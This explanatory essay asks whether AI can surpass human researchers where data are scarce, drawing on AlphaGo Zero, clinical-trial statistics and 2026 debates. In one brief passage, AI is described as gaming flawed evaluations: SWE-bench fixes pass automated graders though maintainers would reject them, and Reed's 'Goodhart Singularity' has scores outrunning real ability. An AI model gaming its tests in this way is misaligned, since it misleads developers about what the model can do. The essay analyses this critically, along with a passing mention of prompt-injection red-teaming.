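# Whether AI that needs a lot of data can become superhuman in sciences where data are scarce

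## What the question asks

The question is whether AI can become better than the best human researchers in data-scarce domains, or whether the shortage of data limits how good it can get. A domain is data-scarce if relevant observations are few, slow or expensive to obtain. AI systems learn from data, and they have surpassed humans by the widest margin in fields such as board games, where a computer can produce the data itself. In most experimental science, a researcher who wants one more data point has to do something like grow cells, launch a satellite or recruit a patient.

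A game of Go and a drug trial are near opposite extremes in how easily they produce clear data. In Go, two players place stones on a 19-by-19 board, and whoever controls more of it at the end wins. A computer can play a whole game against itself at almost no cost, and the rules determine the winner. The program AlphaGo Zero became superhuman by training only on such games, as *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) recounts. A drug trial takes years. Doctors give the drug to some patients and a placebo to the rest, then wait. The results are noisy because patients differ, and some would have recovered or died whatever they took.

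Suppose a drug cuts the death rate of some disease from 10% to 8%, and a trial puts 1,000 patients in each group. On average, 100 people die in the placebo group and 80 in the treated group. But chance typically shifts that difference by about 13 deaths (its standard deviation), so roughly one such trial in sixteen would show at least as many deaths in the treated group as in the placebo group. For a four-in-five chance of passing the usual 5% test of statistical significance, the doctors would need about 3,200 patients in each group. Random error shrinks only with the square root of the number of patients, so halving it takes four times as many. A programmer training an AI to play Go can generate four times as many games by leaving the computer running overnight, whereas doctors have to recruit the extra patients.

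### Two kinds of learning

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts those weights in response to examples (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). "Training" here means any learning that changes the weights, whether in the first long pass through internet text (pre-training) or in later rounds.

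A model's weights normally stay fixed after release, but it can still learn a new task within a session from what it reads or tries. This is called in-context learning. For example, a model shown a few sentences translated into an invented code may well translate the next one correctly. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) points out that most designs also lack a long-term memory that the model can edit. What the model learned is therefore lost when the session ends, unless someone saves it and feeds it back in.

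Sample efficiency is how little data or experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. It can be measured in two different ways. One counts all the data used to train a model's weights, and language models do badly on this measure. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed this among GPT-3's weaknesses in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced the model. They noted that GPT-3 had seen far more text than a person sees in a lifetime.

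For in-context learning, we count only the examples in the session, and by that measure GPT-3 did much better. It typically got 10 to 100 worked examples of a task, whereas the older practice of retraining for each task usually took thousands to hundreds of thousands. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) draws the same contrast for current models, describing them as many orders of magnitude less efficient than people in pre-training and much better in context, though still well behind people.

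The in-context figure leaves out the data the model had already been trained on. Brown and colleagues could not tell whether GPT-3 learned its new tasks from scratch or recognised tasks it had met in training, and they suspected that the answer varied from task to task. They added that the same uncertainty applies to people. A chemist who masters a technique after one demonstration has already had twenty years of schooling. The difference may hardly matter for ordinary office work, but it matters a good deal at the frontier of a science, because the training data may contain nothing to recognise.

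The two efficiencies can also change separately. Lee and colleagues trained language models on equal amounts of text, but had some of them pause at intervals and run extra passes over what they had just read. On unfamiliar code, the pausing models predicted as well as the ordinary ones after reading less than half as much of it. Training them took several times as much computation. The models had at most 1.2 billion weights, tiny by current standards, so the exact ratio may not hold for large ones.

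In medicine, the question can take two forms. One is how much a model can learn from reading the results of a new 300-patient trial when it has to judge the drug. The other is whether all the trials ever run provide enough data to train a model into a first-rate judge of drugs in general.

### How machines make their own data

In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, and training makes it more likely to repeat those that score well. The scores can come from a verifier, a procedure that checks whether an answer is right, such as the rules of a game or a proof checker (a program that tests each step of a mathematical proof). In self-play, a system generates its own training data by playing against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

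Synthetic data are training data produced by a model or program rather than by people or measurement. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, an essay from a technology interview show, treats reinforcement learning as a way of making them. Developers use computation to generate many attempts, the verifier picks out the good ones, and the model is trained to produce more like those. This works only if some of the attempts succeed.

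A simulator is a program that predicts what would happen in the world, so that researchers can consult it instead of running an experiment. The rules of Go are a perfect simulator, because they fix exactly what each move does to the board, and they are also a perfect verifier. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) attributes both the strength and the limits of the AlphaGo programs to the precision of these rules, which allowed self-play to generate the data.

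Nobody has a complete set of rules for how the human body works. A program that simulated a patient's response to a new drug would therefore depend on past measurements, and it would be least reliable where those are scarce, which is usually where researchers most want an answer. The closest thing to a verifier for a drug is a clinical trial, which is expensive and produces noisy results.

### Faster, more numerous or better minds

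"Superhuman" can mean several things. In his book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes his definitions. A speed superintelligence does all that a human intellect can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance far exceeds that of any existing system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and, in Bostrom's words, "vastly qualitatively smarter". It would think better than the best people even as a single copy running at ordinary speed. According to the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 5*, Bostrom compares its advantage over humans to the gap between humans and other animals.

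The dispute over scarce data concerns the quality of an AI's thinking rather than its speed or the number of copies. A thousand copies of a good statistician, each thinking a thousand times faster than a person, could run every sensible analysis of the 2,000-patient trial in an afternoon. The records would still contain about 180 deaths, which may be too few to tell a useful drug from a useless one. Sandberg (2018) expects that interaction with the physical world may be hard to speed up, partly because large mechanical devices respond slowly. Extra copies could supervise extra trials if someone supplied the clinics and patients, but the new observations would then come from the clinics and patients. In Go, by contrast, speed and extra copies add experience directly, because a faster computer plays more games.

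A better mind might learn more from the same 180 deaths. It might notice that the drug helps only patients with a certain gene, or design a follow-up trial that answers the question with a tenth as many people. The main disagreement is over how large such gains can be.

Human researchers have the same 180 deaths to work with, though, so scarce data could hold people and machines back equally. Scarcity would keep AI below the best humans only if people learn more than machines do from a few observations, or bring something to the problem that machines lack. Otherwise AI could be superhuman in a field that still moves slowly.

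Bostrom says each of the three forms of superintelligence is best suited to different tasks, which he calls its direct reach. But any of them could in time build the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. A large number of fast, unremarkable AI researchers might therefore produce a mind better than any of their own. Whether they could do so without scarce data is a separate question, and much of the later argument depends on it.

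### Three ways to be short of data

"Not enough data" can refer to several problems with different remedies. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, distinguishes problems of quantity, quality and coverage. Its examples come from training AI systems, but the distinctions apply just as well to science.

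Data are scarce in quantity when they are of the right kind but there are too few of them, so more of the same would help. If a disease has four hundred known patients in the world, a trial may enroll only a few dozen, and each additional patient would make the result more precise.

Data lack quality when they cover the right subject badly. A database might list how strongly thousands of compounds bind to a protein, using papers from fifty laboratories that worked at different temperatures and with different methods. If two entries for the same compound differ tenfold, adding ten thousand more like them may only teach a model how the laboratories differ. Someone has to measure the binding again, carefully. Forethought's equivalent example from AI training is a better expert demonstrating the same skill.

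Data lack coverage when they leave something out altogether. Drug trials have usually excluded pregnant women, so a trial with a hundred thousand other volunteers may reveal very little about them. Data on how to do research have similar gaps. A published paper describes the procedure that worked but seldom the months of failed attempts before it, so a model that has read every paper in a field may never have seen how researchers found the procedures that worked. Forethought describes a close parallel in finance, where training data showed finished spreadsheets without the steps that produced them.

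Plentiful data in one domain does not automatically make up for missing data in another. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by one method, but *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on chess cannot play Go well. Transfer, the use of what was learned in one domain to perform better in another, failed between these two board games. Language models are trained on a much broader range of material than a chess network, so this example suggests that transfer to data-scarce sciences may fail but does not prove that it will.

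### With the data that exist, or with more

People often argue about whether AI can outdo scientists without agreeing on whether the AI may run experiments.

If AI is not allowed to collect new data, the question is whether it can surpass the best researchers using the data that exist now. The answer depends on how much those data contain that nobody has noticed, and on how well AI can extract it. The fair comparison is with a team of human experts who have the same data. An AI that had read every trial report might spot that two abandoned drugs both helped the same small group of patients, but it could not find in those reports what a drug does to people who have never taken it.

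If the AI may gather more data, its success also depends on what experiments cost, how long they take, how well it chooses them, and whether it gets permission to run them. The fair comparison is then with a human team that has the same laboratory and budget. A larger budget can't remove every delay, since five-year survival takes five years to observe, although doctors can sometimes use an earlier sign instead, such as the shrinking of a tumour.

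Someone can consistently answer no if AI has only the existing data and yes if experiments are allowed. Forethought expects AI eventually to learn real-world work from as little data as people need, but still allows time to collect those data. It calculates that a thousand people in one occupation would record about 300 years of experience within four months, using screen recordings and head cameras. This works for jobs because people are already doing the work, but the estimate does not carry over to drug research, where a trial has to be run before its outcome can be recorded.

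There are three competing views on these questions. The first is that present AI systems owe their abilities to enormous amounts of data, and will stay below the best people in fields where that much data doesn't exist. The second is that machines can generate the data they need, using verifiers and simulators in much of science the way they used the rules in Go. The third is that AI will first master AI research, where experiments run on computers, and will invent learners that need no more data than a person does.

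## The view that scarce data will cap what AI can do in research

Two essays from 2026 argue that scarce data will hold AI back. In May, Tom Reed (2026) argued in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI needs practice in the real world, which no datacentre can supply. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts the Dwarkesh Podcast, published his essay on AI's dependence on data in June. Both were writing mainly about office work and how fast AI could improve itself, so their arguments need some adjusting before they apply to a laboratory. Neither writer thinks superintelligence is impossible. They describe a cap on what AI can do with the data it has now, and Reed expects that cap to rise slowly as AI gathers experience.

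### Patel: each skill needs its own examples

Patel starts by claiming that AI has improved mainly because developers gave it more and better data, and only a little because it became a better learner. He sees a clue in how quickly rivals catch up. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported that the best open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. A rival can easily copy data by asking a leading model many questions and training on its answers, but it can't copy training tricks that way, so Patel infers that data must matter more. The inference is loose, since tricks also spread through papers and staff who change employers.

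Patel later tested the claim directly with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a published training recipe and a public body of text to represent that year's progress. They trained small models on combinations of the two and scored them on ten fairly easy sets of questions. Six years of better data reduced the computation needed to reach the same score by a factor of 12, compared with only 3.7 for six years of better recipes.

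Patel and Han warn against concluding that work on the models hardly mattered, because much of it went into making very large training runs possible, which an experiment on small models can't detect. They also suspect that large models gain less from carefully chosen text, because they have room to absorb the bad text too. And the experiment measured how much computation was saved, not whether models learned more from each example. Patel was unsure about the latter in April, when Dwarkesh Podcast's *What I've been thinking about this weekend* listed it among his open questions.

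His next argument is about reinforcement learning, which can reward a good attempt only if the model makes one. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries on average, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 tries, and training can build on that success. If it solves the problem once in a billion tries, the chance falls to about one in a million, and developers will almost certainly have 1,000 failures and no way to tell which came closest. According to the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, a widely used training method already has models make hundreds to thousands of attempts at each task.

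This step is almost pure arithmetic, but how often a model starts out with almost no chance of success is an empirical question. Developers can reduce the problem by rewarding partial progress or by starting with easier versions of the task. Both remedies work well if someone knows what partial progress looks like, but people may disagree even about that in research on a disease that nobody understands.

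Developers can also raise the odds by showing the model how experts do the task. This leads to Patel's most contestable claim, that each skill needs its own expert examples and needs them in bulk. He points to job advertisements from Mercor and Surge, two companies that supply training data. They want people to turn old documents into polished Word files, lawyers to draft realistic securities filings, and management consultants to write template market research. Patel says each skill takes at least hundreds of experts, who produce examples, write marking schemes and explain their reasoning. An educated person, by contrast, doesn't need a hundred professors to learn another programming language. (He also offers numerical comparisons, which put people thousands to millions of times ahead of models in sample efficiency.)

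People in the data business report the same dependence on experts. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article from the AI news site Transformer, quotes Peter McIntyre, whose company builds practice tasks for several leading AI developers. Some of these tasks train models to resist prompt injection, an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the model reads. Only people who are good at such attacks can build these tasks, and McIntyre says there are "only so many top red teamers in the world that you can hire".

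All this spending shows that developers find tailored examples worth the money. It doesn't show that a model couldn't acquire the skill without them, because buying examples may just be the quickest route. Patel has since offered some evidence against the need for them. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, a November discussion, Patel (2026) said that public training text had improved mainly through better filtering and better synthetic data. Machine-learning researchers did that work without being experts in any other field. But his remark covers pre-training, and expert examples are used mostly at later stages.

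Patel concedes that this may not matter much for ordinary office work. A developer pays to train a skill once and spreads the cost over billions of sessions, so even very inefficient training can be profitable. Some parts of research, such as statistical analysis and standard laboratory protocols, also recur often enough for this to work. But a discovery happens only once. Experts can show a model how to run a routine blood test, but nobody can show it how to cure Alzheimer's disease, because nobody has done it. On Patel's argument, AI should be weakest in the parts of science that are new each time.

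### Patel's change of mind

Patel ended his June essay by asking whether AI systems that learn inefficiently could still solve the research problems that keep them from learning as humans do. He answers yes in the promised sequel, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), published on 13 November. He expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks it could plausibly arrive as early as 2027.

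In the discussion, Patel still calls present systems worse than people at almost everything, and complains that GPT-6 can't be his video editor. But he has raised his estimate of how much a poor learner can achieve. His main evidence comes from mathematics, where models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023. By the autumn of 2026, OpenAI was announcing that one had solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved the prize problem without being able to do either.

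He thinks AI research rewards the same mix of persistence and wide reading, since developers mostly want to know whether a change makes a model measurably better. If AI researchers invented a learner as efficient as a person, Patel's June argument would no longer apply to it. Others doubt this will happen quickly. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports several of their arguments, including one by Luis Garicano and Alex Imas that new ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

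One reader of the June essay, commenting on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, called the plan circular because it relies on systems that can't learn as people do to discover how people learn. Another replied that the search would use a lot of resources but that the plan wasn't contradictory. The second reader's argument is stronger, because evolution is extremely wasteful and still produced efficient brains. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years, so the plan could be coherent and still be slow.

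### Reed: practice needs a source of problems

Reed intends his argument to hold even if AI becomes far more sample-efficient. He disputes the idea that a datacentre full of automated AI researchers, cut off from the rest of the economy, would soon be superhuman at everything.

Reed begins by claiming that neither people nor AI systems get good at most things without practice. If models had a single general intelligence that grew with each generation, their skills should rise together. Reed observes that they don't, since a model can outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at noughts and crosses. He cites Mechanize, a company that builds training tasks, where an engineer typically spends a week fixing one observed failure in a leading model. His premise is empirical, and he admits that he may be underrating how well reinforcement learning generalises. The evidence is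 mixed. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Patel notes that developers first built them for school mathematics and simple coding, and that the same models proved useful in many other fields.

Reed then argues that AI companies lack the data to practise most tasks, because no record of the tasks exists. The internet mostly holds description, commentary and advice. Code is the great exception, since the text a programmer writes is the work itself. He guesses that if the internet had never existed, progress in AI coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour, and he thinks most other tasks are in that position now. He gives the example of Dominion, a card game with plenty of strategy advice online. Claude, Anthropic's model, writes compellingly about the game but isn't great at playing it. Reed compares this to training AlphaZero on chess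 commentary instead of chess games.

Whether records exist is also an empirical question, and the answer differs by task. The usual reply is that better learners will need less data, but Reed answers that even an enormous gain in sample efficiency achieves nothing if no relevant data exist. A learner that becomes a thousand times more efficient needs only a thousand examples for a task that used to take a million, but someone still has to supply them.

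This premise is conceptual, and it is true by definition if "relevant data" means anything that bears on the task. But then the total is hardly ever zero. A doctor who meets a disease for the first time already knows a good deal of physiology, and engineers landed people on the Moon with no earlier crewed landing to learn from. If "relevant data" means only records of the same task, the total often is zero, but a good enough learner might manage with other kinds of data. Reed needs a claim between these two, that knowledge from elsewhere isn't enough to produce skill without practice. That claim is empirical, and much harder to establish than the arithmetic.

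### Goodhart's law and Hayek's markets

Reed gives two reasons to doubt that AI could make its own practice material with simulations. The first is that an AI in a datacentre can't tell whether it is improving at a task it has no contact with, and can improve only its score on some test. He appeals to Goodhart's law, the principle that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. For example, a school that wants better-educated pupils may track exam results. If it then ties teachers' pay to those results, teachers will drill pupils in past papers, and the results will improve faster than the pupils' education does.

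The same thing can happen without anyone cheating. Suppose a program predicts how well each of 10,000 candidate drugs will work, and its errors vary as widely as the drugs' true quality. Suppose also that quality and error are independent and both follow a bell curve. If researchers pick the drug with the highest prediction, it probably scored well both because it is good and because the error was in its favor, so on average only half its apparent lead over a typical candidate is real. Picking the top scorer still helps in this case. The problem gets worse if an AI can design any molecule, because its search will then move towards the molecules the program overrates most.

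Reed gives a real example from coding, a test called SWE-bench in which models fix faults in existing software. The people who maintain that software would reject almost half of the fixes that automatic graders accept, so a model could improve its score a lot without becoming much more useful to them. If automated researchers improve their successors against tests like this, Reed expects what he calls a "Goodhart Singularity", in which the scores suggest superintelligence but the abilities don't generalise outside the laboratory. The claim that optimising a flawed measure can mislead is conceptual, but how badly it misleads depends on the measure and has to be observed.

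His other reason comes from economics. Friedrich Hayek argued that the knowledge needed to run an economy is scattered among millions of people, and that markets bring it together through prices. Reed notes that Ludwig von Mises made the point earlier, and applies it to training data. People reveal what they want by buying, refusing or haggling. Before a product goes on sale, there may be no fact yet about what customers will think of it, so even an arbitrarily intelligent simulator couldn't look it up. Reed calls this reason the more speculative of the two. He illustrates it with Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about twelve hours. He spends weeks planning his strategy, but his model of the game is useless about five minutes in because the other players don't do what he expected.

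Reed may well be right that some preferences don't exist before people meet the product, but those preferences may still be predictable. Companies forecast demand for new products with moderate success, and a good player of Twilight Imperium is presumably better than Reed at predicting opponents. How much an AI could predict is again an empirical question.

### What carries over to experimental science

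The argument from markets mostly doesn't apply in physics and chemistry, where there are no preferences to discover. A compound binds to a protein just as tightly whether or not anyone ever sells it. Parts of the argument do apply in medicine. Bacteria evolve resistance after doctors start using an antibiotic, and the particular mutations may not exist until then. Patients stop taking tablets that make them feel sick. But most of what scientists want to know is already fixed and just hasn't been measured. An AI can't look up these unmeasured facts, but it can sometimes work them out from facts that people have measured. It has less to work from when predicting a preference that nobody has formed yet.

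The missing records are a problem in science too, but more in some fields than in others. Structural biologists have deposited protein structures in a public database since the 1970s, which gives their field something like its own GitHub (the website where programmers share code). Most laboratories have nothing comparable, since papers leave out most failed attempts and much of the hands-on technique. An AI that has read every paper on growing a difficult kind of cell may be like the model that writes well about Dominion.

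Goodhart's law applies fully here. Drug researchers often can't wait for the outcome they care about, so they track an earlier sign. Because irregular heartbeats predicted sudden death, many doctors in the 1980s gave heart-attack survivors drugs to suppress them. The drugs suppressed them well, but a large trial then found that patients on two of these drugs died more often than patients on a placebo. An AI trained on heartbeat recordings would have kept recommending those drugs. The wait can be much longer for new theories. An interview with the mathematics educator Grant Sanderson on the Dwarkesh Podcast discusses the problem that confirming a conceptual breakthrough can take a century.

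Human scientists face the same shortages of data, so Reed's argument implies a limit on what AI can achieve in a sealed datacentre, but no reason why AI should remain below the best people once both have the same laboratory. Patel argued in June that people learn more than AI from each observation, which is such a reason, but only until someone builds AI that learns as much from each one.

Reed does argue that such a learner will be hard to build. He says automated researchers can't tell which of two learning algorithms is better without testing them on a varied set of real problems. He quotes Herbie Bradley, whose posts helped inspire the essay, as saying that people should not "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world". Reed told Transformer that AI research itself takes skills people learn only by experience, such as running huge computing clusters and judging which ideas are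 worth pursuing. He suspects that automated researchers will be worst at finding new paradigms.

Patel has answered a similar objection from Cindy Wu, who wrote that defining a measure that can't be gamed is most of the work of building general AI. He thinks good measures of learning already exist, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen, or whether a model trained only on texts up to 1700 can work out general relativity. Video games seem a poor stand-in for a drug trial, because they give quick, clear feedback and let the player start again. The historical test is closer to science because the evidence is incomplete, and its answer is already known. But the number of great discoveries is limited, and developers who kept tuning their systems on the same few would run into Goodhart's law themselves.

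### Others who hold parts of this view

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, helped start the era of very large models, but he now thinks that making them larger won't be enough. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* quotes him as saying that the field is "back to the age of research again, just with big computers". In the same article Yann LeCun, formerly of Meta, says, "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs" (large language models). Both men are talking about present methods and are trying to build something better. Neither says that a machine needs masses of data to do science. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Sutskever discusses why people generalise better than models and his company's plan for a model that learns from deployment, which is close to what Reed thinks necessary.

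The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor put more weight on how slow it is to learn in the real world. Transformer describes their case study of self-driving cars, which have taken decades to develop, whereas AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours. A car has to learn on real roads, where safety limits how fast each round of learning can go. Clinical trials are slow for the same reason. In much laboratory work, failed experiments are less dangerous, so the comparison with self-driving cars fits medicine better than chemistry.

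### Replies to these arguments

Patel had made a related complaint in 2025, that models don't learn on the job. He compared using one to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away at her first mistake and giving written notes to the next. Zvi Mowshowitz collected responses on his blog thezvi, in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed with much of the complaint but thought the difference was one of degree. He argued that people learn at work by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, and that reinforcement learning does the same thing less well. In his view, models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each correction, but he thinks both weaknesses are shrinking. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, suspected that the limitation would last until somebody found a trick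 to remove it.

Mowshowitz answers that developers can usually break a long task into short ones that are easy to check. An AI that prepares tax returns can practise finding receipts and filling in forms, with quick feedback on each. Much of a drug trial can be divided this way too, including the statistical plan, the recruitment letters and the dosing schedule. But an AI could do all of these tasks perfectly and still be testing a drug that doesn't work, because only the patients' results can show whether it works.

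Forethought's reply that data shortages will slow an intelligence explosion without preventing it depends on AI inventing better learners. Patel and Han report Greenblatt's point that many past improvements in training text are of a kind that automated researchers could find by training models on different selections of text and comparing the results. So even if Patel was right that data drove past progress, AI might speed up improvements to the data, which would help it invent better learners. This applies to existing text, and new measurements would still have to come from laboratories.

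Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who works on open models, objects to judging AI by its sample efficiency. He doesn't favor the fastest forecasts either, and *State of play of AI progress*, from his newsletter Interconnects, discusses what could slow an intelligence explosion. In his reply on the Dwarkesh Podcast site, he compares the preoccupation with sample efficiency to the bad career strategy of working on your weaknesses instead of using your strengths. He says the brain proves that efficient learning is possible, but copying it might take $100 trillion of research, and the most interesting AI may be quite unlike a person. He considers it certain that the methods developers already have will produce extremely useful systems.

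Patel agreed that developers should keep doing what works. He defended the comparison with people as a way to find out what AI still lacks, and added that a system that learned like a human and had a computer's speed and memory would be far more powerful than anything Lambert describes. The two were partly answering different questions, since Lambert was asking what to build next and Patel was asking what AI would need to match people at everything.

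Lambert's reply is persuasive for data-scarce science if the strengths of machines can make up for their weak learning. A model that has read every paper in chemistry might need only ten measurements to solve a problem that takes a chemist fifty, even though it learns less from each. AI got far in mathematics through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, which suggests that such strengths can compensate to a remarkable extent. But a computer can check a formal proof in moments, so a machine can make thousands of wrong attempts before it finds a right answer. That many failures would be impractical in a laboratory where each test takes a month.

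## The view that machines can generate the data they need

An AI system that needs millions of attempts to learn can still become superhuman if each attempt takes almost no time or money. That happened in Go, and something similar has happened in mathematics. Some researchers expect the same in much of science, with AI systems generating the experience they learn from. David Silver and Richard Sutton have made the broadest case for this. Silver led the development of AlphaGo and its successors at Google DeepMind, and Sutton co-wrote the standard textbook on reinforcement learning. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, has been more specific about which problems suit the method.

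### Silver and Sutton: experience instead of imitation

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) start from the shortage that worries Patel and Reed. They think AI developers have already used most of the human-made data that could still improve a strong model, or soon will. Imitating people also can't produce discoveries, since a theorem nobody has proved isn't in the human record. They therefore want AI systems to learn mainly by acting and observing the results. They argue that the data must improve as the learner does, as happens in self-play, because a learner soon outgrows any fixed way of producing synthetic data.

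Silver and Sutton also want to change where the scores come from. They call a reward grounded if it measures what an action actually did, as when someone rates a cake recipe by eating the cake rather than by reading the recipe. If experts only prejudge an AI's proposals, they will mark down good ideas that they don't appreciate, and the AI can't get much better than its judges. Kahn (2026), in *Longtime Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves*, illustrates this with move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The experts commenting on the game thought the move was a mistake, but it later proved a key to winning. If experts had scored each move as it was played, they would have trained the program not to make that one.

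In most sciences, though, getting a grounded reward requires an experiment. Silver and Sutton expect grounded signals to be plentiful and list dozens, including profits, exam results and climate measurements. But an AI can receive many signals and still learn very little from them. An AI rewarded for lowering carbon dioxide in the atmosphere could read the level every hour, yet it would wait years to see the effect of one policy, and the world economy would be changing the level in the meantime. For an AI looking for stronger materials, Silver and Sutton suggest rewards from a materials simulator. Those rewards would be quick, but only as accurate as the simulator.

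In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton acknowledge some limits on machines generating their own data. They say that earlier reinforcement-learning systems mastered games in simulators with exact rewards but never managed open-ended problems in the real world. They also point out that a new drug would still need trials, and that this delay may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. They expect AI systems to speed up the discovery of drugs and materials by designing and running their own experiments, but the successes they cite come mostly from games and mathematics.

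Silver has since left DeepMind to found a London company, Ineffable Intelligence. Kahn's source says he wants to build "an endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, the largest seed investment ever in Europe. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, two of its investors, Huang and Lin, promise a system that learns without pre-training or imitation "in a world built to teach it". The Next Web's *Sequoia and Nvidia back AlphaGo creator David Silver’s Ineffable Intelligence* noted that the company had no product, revenue or public roadmap, so the money mostly shows that investors trust Silver's record.

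A world built to teach an AI sounds like a simulator, and Sutton seems to have little faith in simulators. According to the summary of his interview in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his co-founder Khurram Javed call synthetic data "a big mistake". They think the world is vastly more complex than any simulator, so a learner has to keep correcting itself against the real world. If they are right, an AI could still learn from its own experience, but in medicine that experience would come from patients and accumulate only as fast as their outcomes could be observed.

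### Hassabis: which problems suit the method

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Hassabis (2024) listed three criteria for a problem suited to AI. The problem should involve searching a vast number of combinations. It should have a clear objective, meaning a number to raise or lower. And there should be plenty of data, an accurate and efficient simulator, or both. The AI uses the data or simulator to learn a model of which combinations are promising, and then searches only among those.

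Go meets all three conditions: it has about 10^170 possible positions, winning is a clear objective, and the rules provide a perfect simulator. In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026), an interview in the journal *Dædalus*, Hassabis explains that AlphaGo got around the size of the search by learning which moves were plausible and looking ahead only along those. His scientific example is AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and learned from about 150,000 structures that biologists had painstakingly measured over decades.

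A search for a new drug meets the first criterion, since chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10^60. The objective is harder to write down, because a drug that lengthens life may also make it miserable. The third criterion is the main obstacle, because few of those molecules have entered a human body and nobody can accurately simulate what they would do there.

As Hassabis says, the criteria describe where AI works with present techniques, so they don't guarantee that AI will solve data-scarce problems. He hopes to bring more problems within reach. He told Semafor that developers were running out of real-world data, but that DeepMind had always created synthetic data, for its games and for AlphaFold. His lecture ends with a bolder conjecture, that a learning algorithm on an ordinary computer can efficiently discover and model any pattern found in nature.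 Even if it is true, the conjecture leaves open how many measurements the algorithm would need. For example, an algorithm might easily learn a pattern from data on a million patients but fail to detect it in data on 2,000.

### How AlphaGo Zero taught itself Go

AlphaGo Zero, which started with the rules of Go and no human games, shows most clearly how a machine can generate its own training data. Its neural network takes a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and a forecast of the result, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The network's weights start out random, so at first both outputs are useless.

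Before each move the program runs a tree search, which explores how the game might continue. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024), an American engineering college, describe what the search records for each move it considers: the network's probability for the move (P), the number of times the search has tried it (N), and the average forecast for the positions it led to (Q). At each step the search follows the move with the highest value of

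Q + c × P × √T ÷ (1 + N),

where T is the total number of tries from that position and c is a constant. The Q term favors moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favors moves to which the network gave a high probability but which the search has seldom tried. When the search reaches a new position, the network forecasts the result from there, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led to it. It does this 1,600 times before choosing a move, which takes about 0.4 seconds.

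Suppose the network gives an obvious capture a probability of 40% and a quiet move 10%. The search tries the capture often at first, finds that the opponent's best reply usually punishes it, and turns to the quiet move. By the end, it might have spent 70% of its tries on the quiet move. Training then adjusts the network so that it will give the quiet move something closer to 70% the next time. Once the game is over, training also moves the network's forecasts towards the actual result. In symbols, the algorithm reduces

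(z − v)² − Σ π log p,

where v is the forecast and z the result, p stands for the network's probabilities and π for the shares from the search. (A further small term discourages large weights.) The better network then guides a better search, which produces better targets, and the cycle repeats.

This works because looking ahead nearly always improves on the network's first guess, which gives the program a better player to imitate. On the Elo rating scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four, a fully trained network scored about 3,055 when it played the move it rated highest and 5,185 when it searched first.

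Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge*, report that AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days, then won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated Lee Sedol. They also trained a larger network for 40 days, on 29 million games. It won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, a version that had beaten the world's top professionals.

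A human professional who played five serious games a day for thirty years would play about 55,000 games. AlphaGo Zero played about 90 times as many in its three-day run. At a steady pace, it would have reached 55,000 in some 48 minutes. After three hours and about 200,000 games, it still played like a human beginner, greedily capturing stones. Comparing the number of games makes the program look less efficient than it was because professionals also learn from teachers and other people's games, but it also leaves out the hundreds of thousands of simulated positions that AlphaGo Zero examined during each game.

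AlphaGo Zero had very poor sample efficiency, but it still became the best Go player in the world. This inefficiency was tolerable because it played about 19 games a second. If each game had cost as much as a patient in a drug trial, perhaps $40,000, the three-day run would have cost nearly $200 billion.

Its play also went beyond what people knew. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Silver recalls watching the 40-day run rediscover the corner patterns that people had refined over thousands of years, then drop some of them in favor of its own, which professionals now study. This answers the objection that a machine trained on its own output can only repeat itself, at least where the rules determine who won each game.

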